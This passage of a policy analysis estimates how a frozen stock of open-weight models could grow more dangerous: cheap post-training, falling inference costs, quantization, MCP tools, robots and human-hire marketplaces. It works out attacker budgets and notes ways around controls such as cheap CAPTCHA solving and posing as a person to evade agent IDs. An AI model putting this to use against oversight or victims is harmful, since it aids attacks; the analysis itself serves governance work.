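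General knowledge barely improved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored 91.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where CAISI had measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, but GLM-5.3 also did much worse than other leading models on a separate test of factual knowledge. What an old base model learned in pre-training probably limits how much post-training can improve it.

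### Whether training itself extends reach

The GLM scores don't show how many of the newly solved tasks GLM-5.2 would have managed in a thousand attempts. Post-training may also work mostly by making rare successes common. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving each version of the model 64 attempts per problem.

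One version of the model learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers to 200 practice questions. Another learned to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The test included 100 HotpotQA questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. The original model solved 77 of them at least once, the version trained by reinforcement learning 81, and the version trained by imitation 73. On single attempts, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than the original, at 33.5% against 36.3%. On mathematics problems without tools, these two models each solved 84 out of 100.

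Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. The evidence that it beats imitation is stronger, at nine questions to one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model favour strategies it already used occasionally, especially good ways of drawing conclusions from what it had found. This can help the model complete more tasks with several dependent steps, where a rare strategy has to work more than once in a row. Imitation replaced the model's varied searches with a narrow set, which cost it some abilities. A careless attempt to improve an old model can therefore leave it less capable than before.

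The difference between adding a skill and making an existing one more reliable matters less for decisions about restricting post-training than it does in theory. An attack that a model could complete once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach for most users. If training raises that rate to one in ten, the model has become more dangerous, whether or not the skill was already in the weights.

### What modest training costs

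The smallest useful training runs cost a few hundred dollars. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on a single problem while the model was trying to solve it. The model made 25,600 attempts in a run, which cost about $500. On one problem, it wrote a graphics chip program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

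A frozen model can match some of this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced the training with written notes. The model recorded practical lessons and promising ideas from its earlier attempts and read them before trying again. With fixed weights, it slightly outperformed the training method on all five mathematics problems they tried, using 83 to 85% less computing. Both methods need a program that scores every attempt, so neither would help much with a laboratory protocol. But for a single problem with a reliable score, stopping training may remove very little capability.

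Training that improves a model across many kinds of work costs more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations takes about a week on 16 H100 chips. That run would cost about $12,000 at roughly $4.50 per chip per hour, the price implied by Wei and colleagues' budget for their hacking experiment. A run ten times as large would cost about $120,000, while developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

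These figures cover only the chips. Building good exercises and graders takes skilled work, and many training runs fail. Z.ai's use of agents suggests that this work is becoming easier to automate. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can post-train another model, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8%, up from 31.7% for GLM-5.2. The stock therefore includes models that can help with their own further training.

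### What this means for a freeze

Suppose a halt on AI training had begun on 1 July 2026. If it had covered all training, GLM-5.2 could have improved only through better harnesses, new tools and more inference compute. If it had covered only the training of new base models, Z.ai could still have released GLM-5.3 six weeks later, with more than twice GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. The kind of training halted would have affected hacking ability more than moving the start date by several months.

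A ban on releases would stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, but anyone with GLM-5.2's weights and enough chips could still train an improved version in private. If one of them put that version online, everyone else could download it without paying for the training.

The draft treaty tries to close these gaps with a separate limit for old models. It would prohibit post-training that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations on models created before the agreement, on the reasoning that governments can't stop people from using weights they already have but can stop large modifications to them.

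Even that limit allows a lot of training. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters per token. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so each token takes about 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations in total. A limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations therefore allows about 310 billion tokens. That is enough for about 4 million practice attempts at 75,000 tokens each, roughly what GLM-5.3 writes per attempt on Z.ai's own coding benchmark. The true number would be lower because processing long inputs also takes computing. Z.ai's card doesn't include the amount of computing used for GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the treaty's limit would have prevented it.

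A lower limit would stop more of these improvements, but it would be harder to enforce. Sixteen chips are much easier to hide than the tens of thousands needed for a new leading model. A company adapting an old model to its own paperwork may also use as much computing as a criminal group teaching it to break into networks. A regime can probably stop the largest post-training runs on old weights, but not the small ones.

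## What it costs to run the same model as hardware and software improve

On the evidence so far, a fixed model could plausibly become three to ten times cheaper to run over three years. The much faster falls in AI prices that people often quote come mostly from newer models that do the same work with less computing, and a freeze would cut off the supply of such models.

### Two falling prices

The price of a *capability* is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given level of performance, while the price of a *fixed model* is the cost of running one particular set of weights.

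Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the first of these. They collected token prices from April 2024 to October 2025, worked out what it cost to run each model on three benchmarks, and fitted the equation

log *P* = *a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *c* × *t*

where *P* is the cost of running the benchmark, *s* the model's score and *t* the date. The number *c* shows how fast the cost falls for a given score. Among the best-value models of each period, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

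The equation holds the score constant but lets the model change. If a small model from 2025 matches the score of a large one from 2024, the price of that score drops even if the large model costs as much to run as before. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The price of a given score still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Some of that drop comes from better software for running models, which would also make a frozen stock cheaper to run, but the rest comes from better models.

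Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. This figure, too, compares different models.

People also easily misread Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. According to the Longterm Wiki's copy of the details, the lag was 6 to 12 months for models with at most 40 billion parameters running on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

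Today's best open model won't necessarily run on a gaming card next year, because it stays the same size. A newer, smaller model catches up with it instead. Had all training stopped in August 2025, the same card would still be running that month's small models. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so these models may take longer to catch up in real use.

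GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released by early September 2026, is a recent example. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page describes it as stronger than GLM-5.2 at a very low cost. It has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion per token, compared with 753 billion and about 40 billion for GLM-5.2. Z.ai trained a new base model for it on 30 trillion tokens, according to Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. So the memory needed for GLM-5.2's level of ability fell by more than half within three months, but GLM-5.2 itself still needed the same amount. A freeze in July 2026 would have left people with only the larger of these two models.

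### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, so it needs 640 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 160 GB at 4 bits. It uses only 18 billion parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 320 billion have to be in memory that can be read quickly.

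Real files are larger than the formula gives because the people who compress them keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. The 4-bit version by NVIDIA (2026) is 3.33 times smaller than the original, not 4 times, or about 192 GB. Another 4-bit file, on Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page, is about 194 GB, or 4.8 bits per parameter. The machine also needs memory for data the model stores about the text it has processed so far, and the same page estimates a total of 264 GB with this included.

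Apple's M5 Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory comes close. It costs about $9,500, according to the programmer's blog jyn.dev. The 194 GB file fits and leaves about 60 GB for everything else. For very long inputs, the owner might need a smaller file, such as Unsloth's 3-bit version of about 154 GB.

The strongest open models need more than one such machine. At 4 bits, the formula gives 377 GB for GLM-5.2 and 800 GB for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is even larger. These numbers will be the same in 2030, so whether people can run the models at home then will depend on how much memory an affordable computer has.

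### How much a token costs

The cost of running a model on a given machine is

cost per token = hourly cost of the machine ÷ tokens per hour

Spread over three years of continuous use, the Mac's price comes to $0.36 an hour, plus electricity. Before the Mac went on sale, jyn.dev estimated that it would generate about 30 tokens per second with GLM-5.3-Flash, or 108,000 an hour. At that speed, a million tokens would cost about $3.35.

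The hosting company Doubleword charges $0.50 per million written tokens for the same model, and $0.25 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. The Mac is therefore an expensive way to get tokens, but it appeals to criminals because no host can monitor the work or close the account.

The price a host charges its customers also includes its profit, which competition can reduce. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates this profit for DeepSeek R1, an open model from January 2025. The host Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. If it used recent chips and good software, its costs were probably no more than $0.23 and $2.96. Competition could therefore cut the input price by a factor of up to 6 but the output price by a factor of less than 2. After that, prices could fall further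 only if the cost per token fell.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The software splits the weights into small groups, often of 128, and finds the range of values in each. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the software spreads 16 levels over the range and replaces every weight with the nearest level. If the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The file shrinks, and the model usually runs faster, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

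Small errors in the weights could matter more for agents than for chatbots, since an agent builds each step on the last. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested this on a hacking skill. The agent received a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and had to write an input that made the program crash. The researchers ran Alibaba's Qwen models on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory, three times on each of ten tasks:

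| Model | Bits | File size (GB) | Runs solved, out of 30 | Typical run on the four hardest tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16 | 54 | 18 | 46 |
| | 8 | 27 | 17 | 25 |
| | 4 | 14 | 19 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 | 70 | 14 | 9 |
| | 8 | 35 | 18 | 6 |
| | 4 | 18 | 15 | 14 |

The differences in solved runs are small enough to be due to chance. Compression nearly halved the running time of the 27B model, but the 4-bit version of the other model was slower than the original. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra work of converting its weights back before each calculation.

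Compressing a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, to 8 bits changed which tasks the agent solved, though each version succeeded in 21 runs. The 8-bit version succeeded in four more runs on hard tasks, partly because it was fast enough to finish within the two-hour limit, but in four fewer on easy tasks. On one task, the original version routinely put a time limit on the commands it ran, while the 8-bit version never did and got stuck in two of its three runs on a command that didn't finish.

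Other experiments also show little loss in final scores at 4 bits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four older coding models on 115 competition problems and found no statistically significant loss, although the largest model's score fell by about 3 points. NVIDIA's 4-bit GLM-5.3-Flash scored 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 82.6% for the original.

An agent can make more mistakes along the way with little change in its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer service for a telecoms company. Compressing the weights of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to 4 bits nearly doubled the share of calls to tools that the agent didn't have, from 19.5% to 38.3%. The success rate only fell from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows up to ten failed calls and the agent could recover.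 When Jang and colleagues counted only runs with at most two failed calls, the compressed model fell almost 17 points behind. The damage depended on the model, and Qwen3.6 showed almost none. Compressing to 8 bits did almost no harm to any of the models.

A 4-bit model that does as well as the original in a laboratory may be easier to catch on a guarded network, where each failed command can raise an alarm. The attacker loses little by using the 4-bit model on a copy of the target's software, where mistakes have no consequences.

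Users can also benefit from compression only once. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, found that a 7-billion-parameter model worked about equally well at every precision from 8 bits down to 3, but that tool use collapsed at 2 bits. Unsloth's 1-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash is 93 GB but keeps only 71% of the original's accuracy in choosing the next token. Some developers take most of the gain before release. DeepSeek published V4-Pro with most of its weights at 4 bits and the rest at 8 (Shan, Quilici and Chen, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026), so owners of that file can't expect another fourfold reduction.

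### Batching, caching and speculative decoding

*Batching* means serving many requests together. To write one token, a chip has to fetch all the weights that the token uses. If it handles 50 requests at once, it can fetch many of those weights once and use them for several requests. This raises total output, but each user waits longer. In an August 2026 measurement in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, each chip produced about 5,900 tokens per second when every user received 25 tokens per second, but only about 200 when every user received 260.

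Users who can wait for results pay much less because their requests can be batched. Batching also lowers the cost of repeated attempts at the same task, since one machine can run many of them at once. An attacker who rents a server may pay far less for 50 attempts than 50 times the cost of one, provided the server has enough memory for the working notes from all of them.

*Caching* avoids processing the same text again. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens to its record of the job, and the harness sends the whole record with every request. Without a cache, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, about 5 million in all. With a cache, the server keeps its calculations for the earlier text and processes only the 100,000 new tokens. SemiAnalysis examined records of real coding agents and found that, in the typical case, a perfect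 cache could supply 99.2% of the input.

Doubleword charges $0.15 per million new input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash and $0.03 per million cached ones. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $3.60 if 1 million are new input, 1 million are output and the rest are cached. Without the cache, the same run would cost about $15.35.

*Speculative decoding* speeds up text generation. A small model predicts the next few tokens, say four, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which can take little longer than generating one token. The large model keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects, then adds the next token itself. If it accepts three, it produces four tokens in roughly the time of one. Some models do this without a second model because their developers trained them to predict several tokens ahead.

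Patel and colleagues report that turning on speculative decoding, which DeepSeek R1 supports, cut the model's cost from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one setting, with no significant effect on accuracy. The saving shrinks when the chip is already busy with a large batch, because checking guessed tokens relies on computing power that would otherwise sit idle. The combined gain from batching and speculative decoding is therefore smaller than the two gains multiplied together. On the Mac, which serves one person, jyn.dev expects such changes to increase speed by about 50%. At 45 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost about $2.23.

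### One model followed over time

SemiAnalysis runs the same open models again and again as software and chips change, which comes closest to showing what would happen to a frozen stock. Software alone produced these changes in output per chip:

| Model | Chip | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | NVIDIA H200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | NVIDIA B200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2 times |
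| DeepSeek V4-Pro | NVIDIA B200 | April to June 2026 | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AMD MI355X | 26 days from April 2026 | 110 times |

The last figure mainly reflects how badly the software worked at first. According to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, the chip began at 20 tokens per second in total and about 2 for each user, which is slower than most people read. Engineers then replaced the makeshift parts of the software and reached 2,256 tokens per second. By contrast, the H200 is an older chip, and Patel and colleagues explain that its software was already close to the hardware's limit. Software gains seem to come mostly in the first months after a model or chip appears, so a model that has been out for a year will probably need new hardware to become much cheaper to run.

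New hardware has helped a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running R1 on two generations of NVIDIA chips, using the hourly cost to a large owner in July 2026. That was $1.17 for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200. The costs per million tokens, counting input and output together, were:

| Tokens per second for each user | H100 | GB200 | H100 cost ÷ GB200 cost |
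|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

At the slowest of these speeds, the formula for cost per token implies that an H100 processed about 2 million tokens an hour and a GB200 about 23 million. The GB200 costs 60% more per hour but processes more than 11 times as many tokens.

The sevenfold saving in the first row is the most relevant to someone who runs attacks in the background. NVIDIA announced the two chips two years apart, so the saving amounts to a factor of about 2.7 a year. This pace may not continue, because much of the saving comes from linking 72 chips in one rack, which suits models like R1 particularly well and which NVIDIA can't introduce a second time. Patel and colleagues found a saving of slightly less than threefold between two AMD chips, the MI325X and the MI355X.

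Stanford's more cautious estimate, that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, would make the same model 2.9 times cheaper to run after three years. Another jump like the one from H100 to GB200, plus modest software gains, would make it about 10 times cheaper. These two figures are the basis for expecting a fixed model to become three to ten times cheaper to run by the end of 2029.

### What could keep the cost up

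Demand for chips is rising faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. SemiAnalysis wrote in August that the price of the fast memory inside AI chips also keeps rising, and large models need a lot of this memory. A better chip lowers the cost per token only if its output grows faster than its price.

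Small users also pay more than the owners of data centres. The hacking experiment by Wei and colleagues implied a price of about $4.50 an hour for an H100, almost four times SemiAnalysis's figure for a large owner's cost. Part of that gap may be due to the figures' different dates, but a shortage would also let those who rent out chips keep prices high even as their own costs fall.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of using a model sometimes rose over time, generally because low-cost platforms had stopped offering it. They excluded these increases from their analysis, which makes sense for measuring technical progress but omits a cost that users of a frozen stock would face. Those users could rent chips and run the weights themselves, but they would need enough requests to fill the large batches that make hosting cheap.

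The fastest software may not support old models. TileRT, a program that runs GLM-5 for a single user about three times as fast as ordinary software, works with only a few models. Its engineers need considerable effort to support each new design. SemiAnalysis had already dropped GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark by August 2026. This problem might shrink under a freeze, because engineers would have no newer open models to work on.

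A restriction regime could affect the cost of running old models. If it stopped large training runs, the chips meant for them might become available to run old models, which would lower prices. If it limited chip production, prices would rise, although people would keep the chips they already had. The choice of harness can change the cost of the same result by a factor of up to 100, so a wasteful harness can cancel out years of savings.

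### How many runs a budget buys

AISI reported that a 100-million-token run in its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models were also cheaper on short tasks that both models in each comparison always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

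AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have differed. Its figure for V4-Pro, $1.19 for 100 million tokens, looks almost too low. AINews reported that the model launched in April at $1.74 per million new input tokens, and at that price $1.19 would buy fewer than 700,000. The price must have fallen, or nearly all of the tokens came from a cache at a tiny fraction of that price, or both.

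Even so, the figure is close to the cost of the computing. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running an August version of the model on NVIDIA's GB300 chips at $0.006 to $0.016 per million tokens. At that rate, 100 million tokens cost $0.60 to $1.60, so DeepSeek could charge $1.19 without necessarily losing money.

GLM-5.2 costs 39 times as much per run as V4-Pro, although it uses fewer parameters per token (about 40 billion compared with 49 billion). V4-Pro's design may handle long inputs more cheaply, but a gap this large probably also reflects how the two companies set their prices. A host that charged less might therefore make GLM-5.2 much cheaper to run without new chips or software.

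With a budget of $1,000, an attacker could afford this many runs:

| Model | Now | After three years of 30% annual falls | After a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 63 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 840 | about 2,450 | about 8,400 |

The same $1,000 buys 11 runs with Opus 4.6 today. If the cost of running GLM-5.2 fell tenfold, a small budget would cover ten times as many attempts, and the model would complete some of the tasks that it solves in only a small share of attempts.

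V4-Pro is already so cheap to run that money hardly limits anyone who wants to attack a single target, but a further fall in cost would let attackers try more targets. At $1.19 per run, one attempt on each of 100,000 companies costs $119,000, which a well-funded criminal group could pay. After a tenfold fall it would cost $11,900, which one person with some savings could afford. Attackers may then try victims who weren't worth the expense before, even though the model is no better at breaking in.

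## New tools that an old model can use

Cheaper computing allows more runs, but a run can only affect what the harness connects the model to. A model from 2026 can use a service that opens in 2030 because it reads the service's instructions while it is running. Most new tools make it easier for an old model to do things it could already do with a web browser and a command line. The main exceptions are tools that act on physical objects and tools that supply a skill or a check the model lacks.

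### One call, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is the dominant open standard for connecting models to tools. A program called an MCP server provides one or more tools, and the harness requests a list of them. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description, and the required inputs.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested models on tools for homes and cars, including a thermostat. A call to it works like this:

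1. The harness copies the tool's entry into the model's input. The tool is named `set_thermostat`, and it needs a zone (such as upstairs or basement), a mode (such as heat or cool) and a temperature as a whole number.
2. The user asks for 20 degrees upstairs, and the model writes a structured call: `{"name": "set_thermostat", "arguments": {"zone": "upstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 20}}`
3. The harness sends the call to the server, which changes the setting.
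4. The server returns a short confirmation. The harness adds it to the model's input, and the model continues.

If the model had written "first floor" as the zone, the server could have returned an error listing the valid zones, and the model could have tried again. The model learned to read such entries and fill in the inputs during training, which didn't have to include this thermostat.

### The growth of digital tools

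In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted about 4,888 public MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,436 in February 2026, spread over 19,388 servers. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers. The two server counts come from different directories, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

Use of MCP has also grown quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that software kits for building MCP connections had over 90 million downloads in November 2025 and over 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August.

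The number of servers overstates how much is available. Ten packages account for about 65% of the installations AgentMarketIndex could measure, and it has no usage data for two thirds of its list. API Evangelist examined 3,060 published MCP items and found only 672 servers it could reach.

The function of the tools matters more than their number. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools. A browser tool lets a model click and fill in forms on any website. Desktop control lets it do the same in ordinary programs, and code execution runs whatever code it writes. With these three tools, a model can use services that have no MCP server, including services that open years after the model's release.

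Stein found 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. AgentMarketIndex also lists 136,559 services under x402, a standard that lets software automatically pay for what it uses.

A shortage of programmers probably won't limit this growth. The share of new MCP servers showing signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A frozen stock includes good coding models, so its users could have an old model write the code to connect to a new service.

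### Tools that act on the physical world

Physical tools are much rarer. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools in Stein's data and 90% of server downloads. The few servers for high-stakes work include one kind for steering drones.

Robots can suddenly become available to agents, because the software that connects them can be released long after the robots were built. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe ROS MCP, which connects agents to robots that already run the widely used Robot Operating System, from robot dogs to industrial machines. The owner doesn't have to change the robot's code.

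Remote laboratories run experiments that customers specify in software. Stein's classification groups laboratory equipment with robotic arms, but it covers only public tools, so it is a poor guide to laboratories that serve customers with accounts.

Agents can also hire people. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software post tasks and hold the payment until the work is done. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. In December, it advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

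Far less work than that takes place. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 listings, 99 of them posted through software channels, with a median price of $25 per worker. Only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of the 779 that offered real tasks, 378 required physical action and 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer. Two rival markets were almost empty. A WIRED reporter who offered his services for $5 an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

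However, an agent with money and a plausible task would probably find a worker quickly, since the typical listing in February drew 29 applications.

### Old models with unfamiliar tools

Liu and colleagues gave nine open models the same 2,748 requests and changed only how the tools were presented. In the ordinary form, each function is a separate tool. In another, a single tool covers all the functions of a device, and the model must name the function it wants and supply its inputs, either in one long list or grouped together. All versions could do exactly the same things. The success rates of five of the models, in per cent, were:

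| Model | Year | Separate tools | One tool, listed inputs | One tool, grouped inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 76 | 75 | 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77 | 36 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 77 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2026 | 79 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 84 | 83 | 20 |

The 2024 model was only 8 points behind the best 2026 model with separate tools. It did better than two models from 2025 and one from 2026 with unfamiliar forms, so age was a poor guide to performance there. The main risk for an old model is therefore that tool designs become less like the ones it learned.

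Malformed calls explain much of the damage. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept calling the separate functions by name after they had been merged into the combined tool. When the researchers' software carried out the action the model evidently meant, its success rate rose by 69 percentage points. Forcing its first call into a valid form raised the rate from 7% to 74%. A programmer in 2030 could likewise put a translation layer between an old model and a new service without changing the weights.

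*Lost state* is harder to repair. Some tools require several calls in a row, and the model must repeat a reference number from the first call in the later ones. When changing a setting worked this way, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 28%, although it followed the procedure 97% of the time when given one simple instruction. In another version, the model had to look up a tool's inputs before using it. Six of the seven models outside the Qwen3.5 family scored between 3% and 29%, while the two Qwen3.5 models scored at least 75%. A one-sentence reminder raised Qwen3-4B's score on this version from 7% to 52%, but helped little when it had to repeat a reference number.

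This weakness may matter more as tools change. MCP servers can't rely on a continuing connection to keep track of an agent's work. According to the protocol's documentation, the model must carry references, such as a shopping basket's ID number, from one call to the next. A harness could do this for the model, but someone would have to build it.

Recent models still struggle with long tool lists, and API Evangelist mentions a server that gives an agent 588 tool definitions. GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate varied by 32 points between equivalent presentations, and was lowest when the model saw the functions of all twelve device types at once. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of computer use, the closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.9% when software first selected the relevant tools and 18.0% when it didn't. Filtering fixes most of this problem, and an old model can use a newer filter.

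Images set a firmer limit, because a model that accepts only text can't use a screenshot, however well someone describes the tool. It needs a second model to read the screen. Even open models that accept images have trouble with unfamiliar screens. They score above 80% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, but the best reaches only 55.1% on *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where they do worst on different versions of Linux and different graphical interfaces. By 2030 many programs will look different, and an old model may have about as much trouble with them.

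Written instructions helped open models far more than closed ones in *NIBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks with and without a written procedure. Without the procedure, scores fell by an average of 0.09 points for the closed models and 0.38 for the open models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The open models ran on local machines, so the result may not hold for the largest open models. In October 2026, MCP's developers began testing a way to distribute such procedures, called skills. If experts publish more of them, old open models could get much better at routine technical work.

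New tools would help an old model less on long jobs that need planning. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared 16 open models with GPT-5 on 30 tool-use tasks. The best open model, Gemma 4 26B, matched GPT-5 overall, but GPT-5 was better at long plans with lasting constraints, and neither was reliable at them.

### Taking tools away

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but the owner of an online service can restrict access to it at any time. The set of tools *T*(*t*) can therefore shrink, and a government can influence it years after a model's release.

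MCP's documentation requires servers to check who may use a tool and to limit how often they use it. A server can also show different tools to different callers. If a bank runs a check on its own server, the check applies whatever model made the request. The documentation also recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, but that check runs in the user's own software, so a criminal can delete it.

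Websites can block automated visitors by setting visual puzzles, looking for unnatural behaviour, or requiring an account tied to an identity document. Puzzles offer little protection, since research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found services where people solved them for as little as $1 per thousand. Identity documents are harder to get around, although some listings on RentAHuman were for help with that. Simple screening would have caught many of these listings. Seven rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one wrongly, but Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after studying the same listings.

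Stein suggests requiring a human to authenticate large transfers and legal registrations. Stein also discusses proposals for agent IDs, which would let a website distinguish agents from people. If only approved developers could issue these IDs, a privately run copy of an old model would not have one. This would shut out much of a frozen stock, including copies used by honest businesses, unless users could pass the old model off as a person.

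Regulators could reach a large part of the market through a few companies. Registered businesses published only 8,469 of the 177,436 tools in Stein's data, but their servers account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. Some of these tools, such as Microsoft's browser-control software, run on the user's machine and are as hard to withdraw as model weights. They are also the hardest to regulate by purpose, because the same browser tool can fetch a necessary file or malware. Payments are a better point of control where money passes through banks, but cryptocurrency has less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a transfer. The law on hired labour is further behind, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues.

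### New kinds of harm and easier versions of old ones

A new tool adds a new kind of danger only if the model could not have achieved the same result with the tools available at its release. Most digital tools do not meet this condition. A payment server makes fraud faster and more reliable because the agent no longer has to work through a web page built for people, but a model with a browser could already attempt the same fraud. Marketplaces for hired labour were also abused long before agents could post jobs on them. Mehta and Deshkumar cite studies that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse. The difference now is that software can recruit many people at once without a human organiser.

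Specialised software can give an old model new skills. A program that designs molecules or finds flaws in machine code may contain knowledge that the old weights lack, and the model only has to call it correctly. A laboratory that returns measurements can show the model whether a protocol works. Repeated attempts help little with laboratory protocols because testing each one is slow and expensive. If an agent could order a hundred tests and read the results, the same weights could improve a protocol by trial and error. The laboratory would still control which experiments it accepts, and the model would still have to propose something close enough to work.

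Networked machines that move things extend an old model's reach most clearly, because in 2026 a model couldn't operate a robot that had no network connection. How much this adds by 2030 depends mainly on how many vehicles, factories and laboratories accept outside commands, and on how carefully their owners check who sends those commands. For purely digital harm, new tools will probably let the same stock of models reach more victims with less effort, but add few kinds of attack that the models couldn't already try.

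## Ageing knowledge and how retrieval repairs it

A model's training data ends at a certain date, its *knowledge cutoff*, so the knowledge in frozen weights becomes more outdated every year, even if the model is connected to new services. Retrieving current documents partly makes up for this. In one test on changed software, retrieval recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy. Newly found security flaws are easier to look up because developers publish the fixes.

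### What goes out of date

A model from 2026 has no information about the elections, software versions and security flaws of 2029, or about a new tax refund that a scammer could use as a pretext that year. Its skills last much longer. It will still be able to find a mistake in a program, most chemistry will be the same, and people will still react to fear, flattery and urgency. A scammer with an old model has to look up a current pretext, but the model's methods of persuasion will still work.

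A model's knowledge is already thin for the period leading up to its training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on medical guidelines from different years. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A likely reason is that few documents mention a recent guideline when training begins, while thousands mention the one it replaced. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found a similar result when it tested eight models on medical questions whose answers had changed. The models often gave the old answer because their training data was full of older literature.

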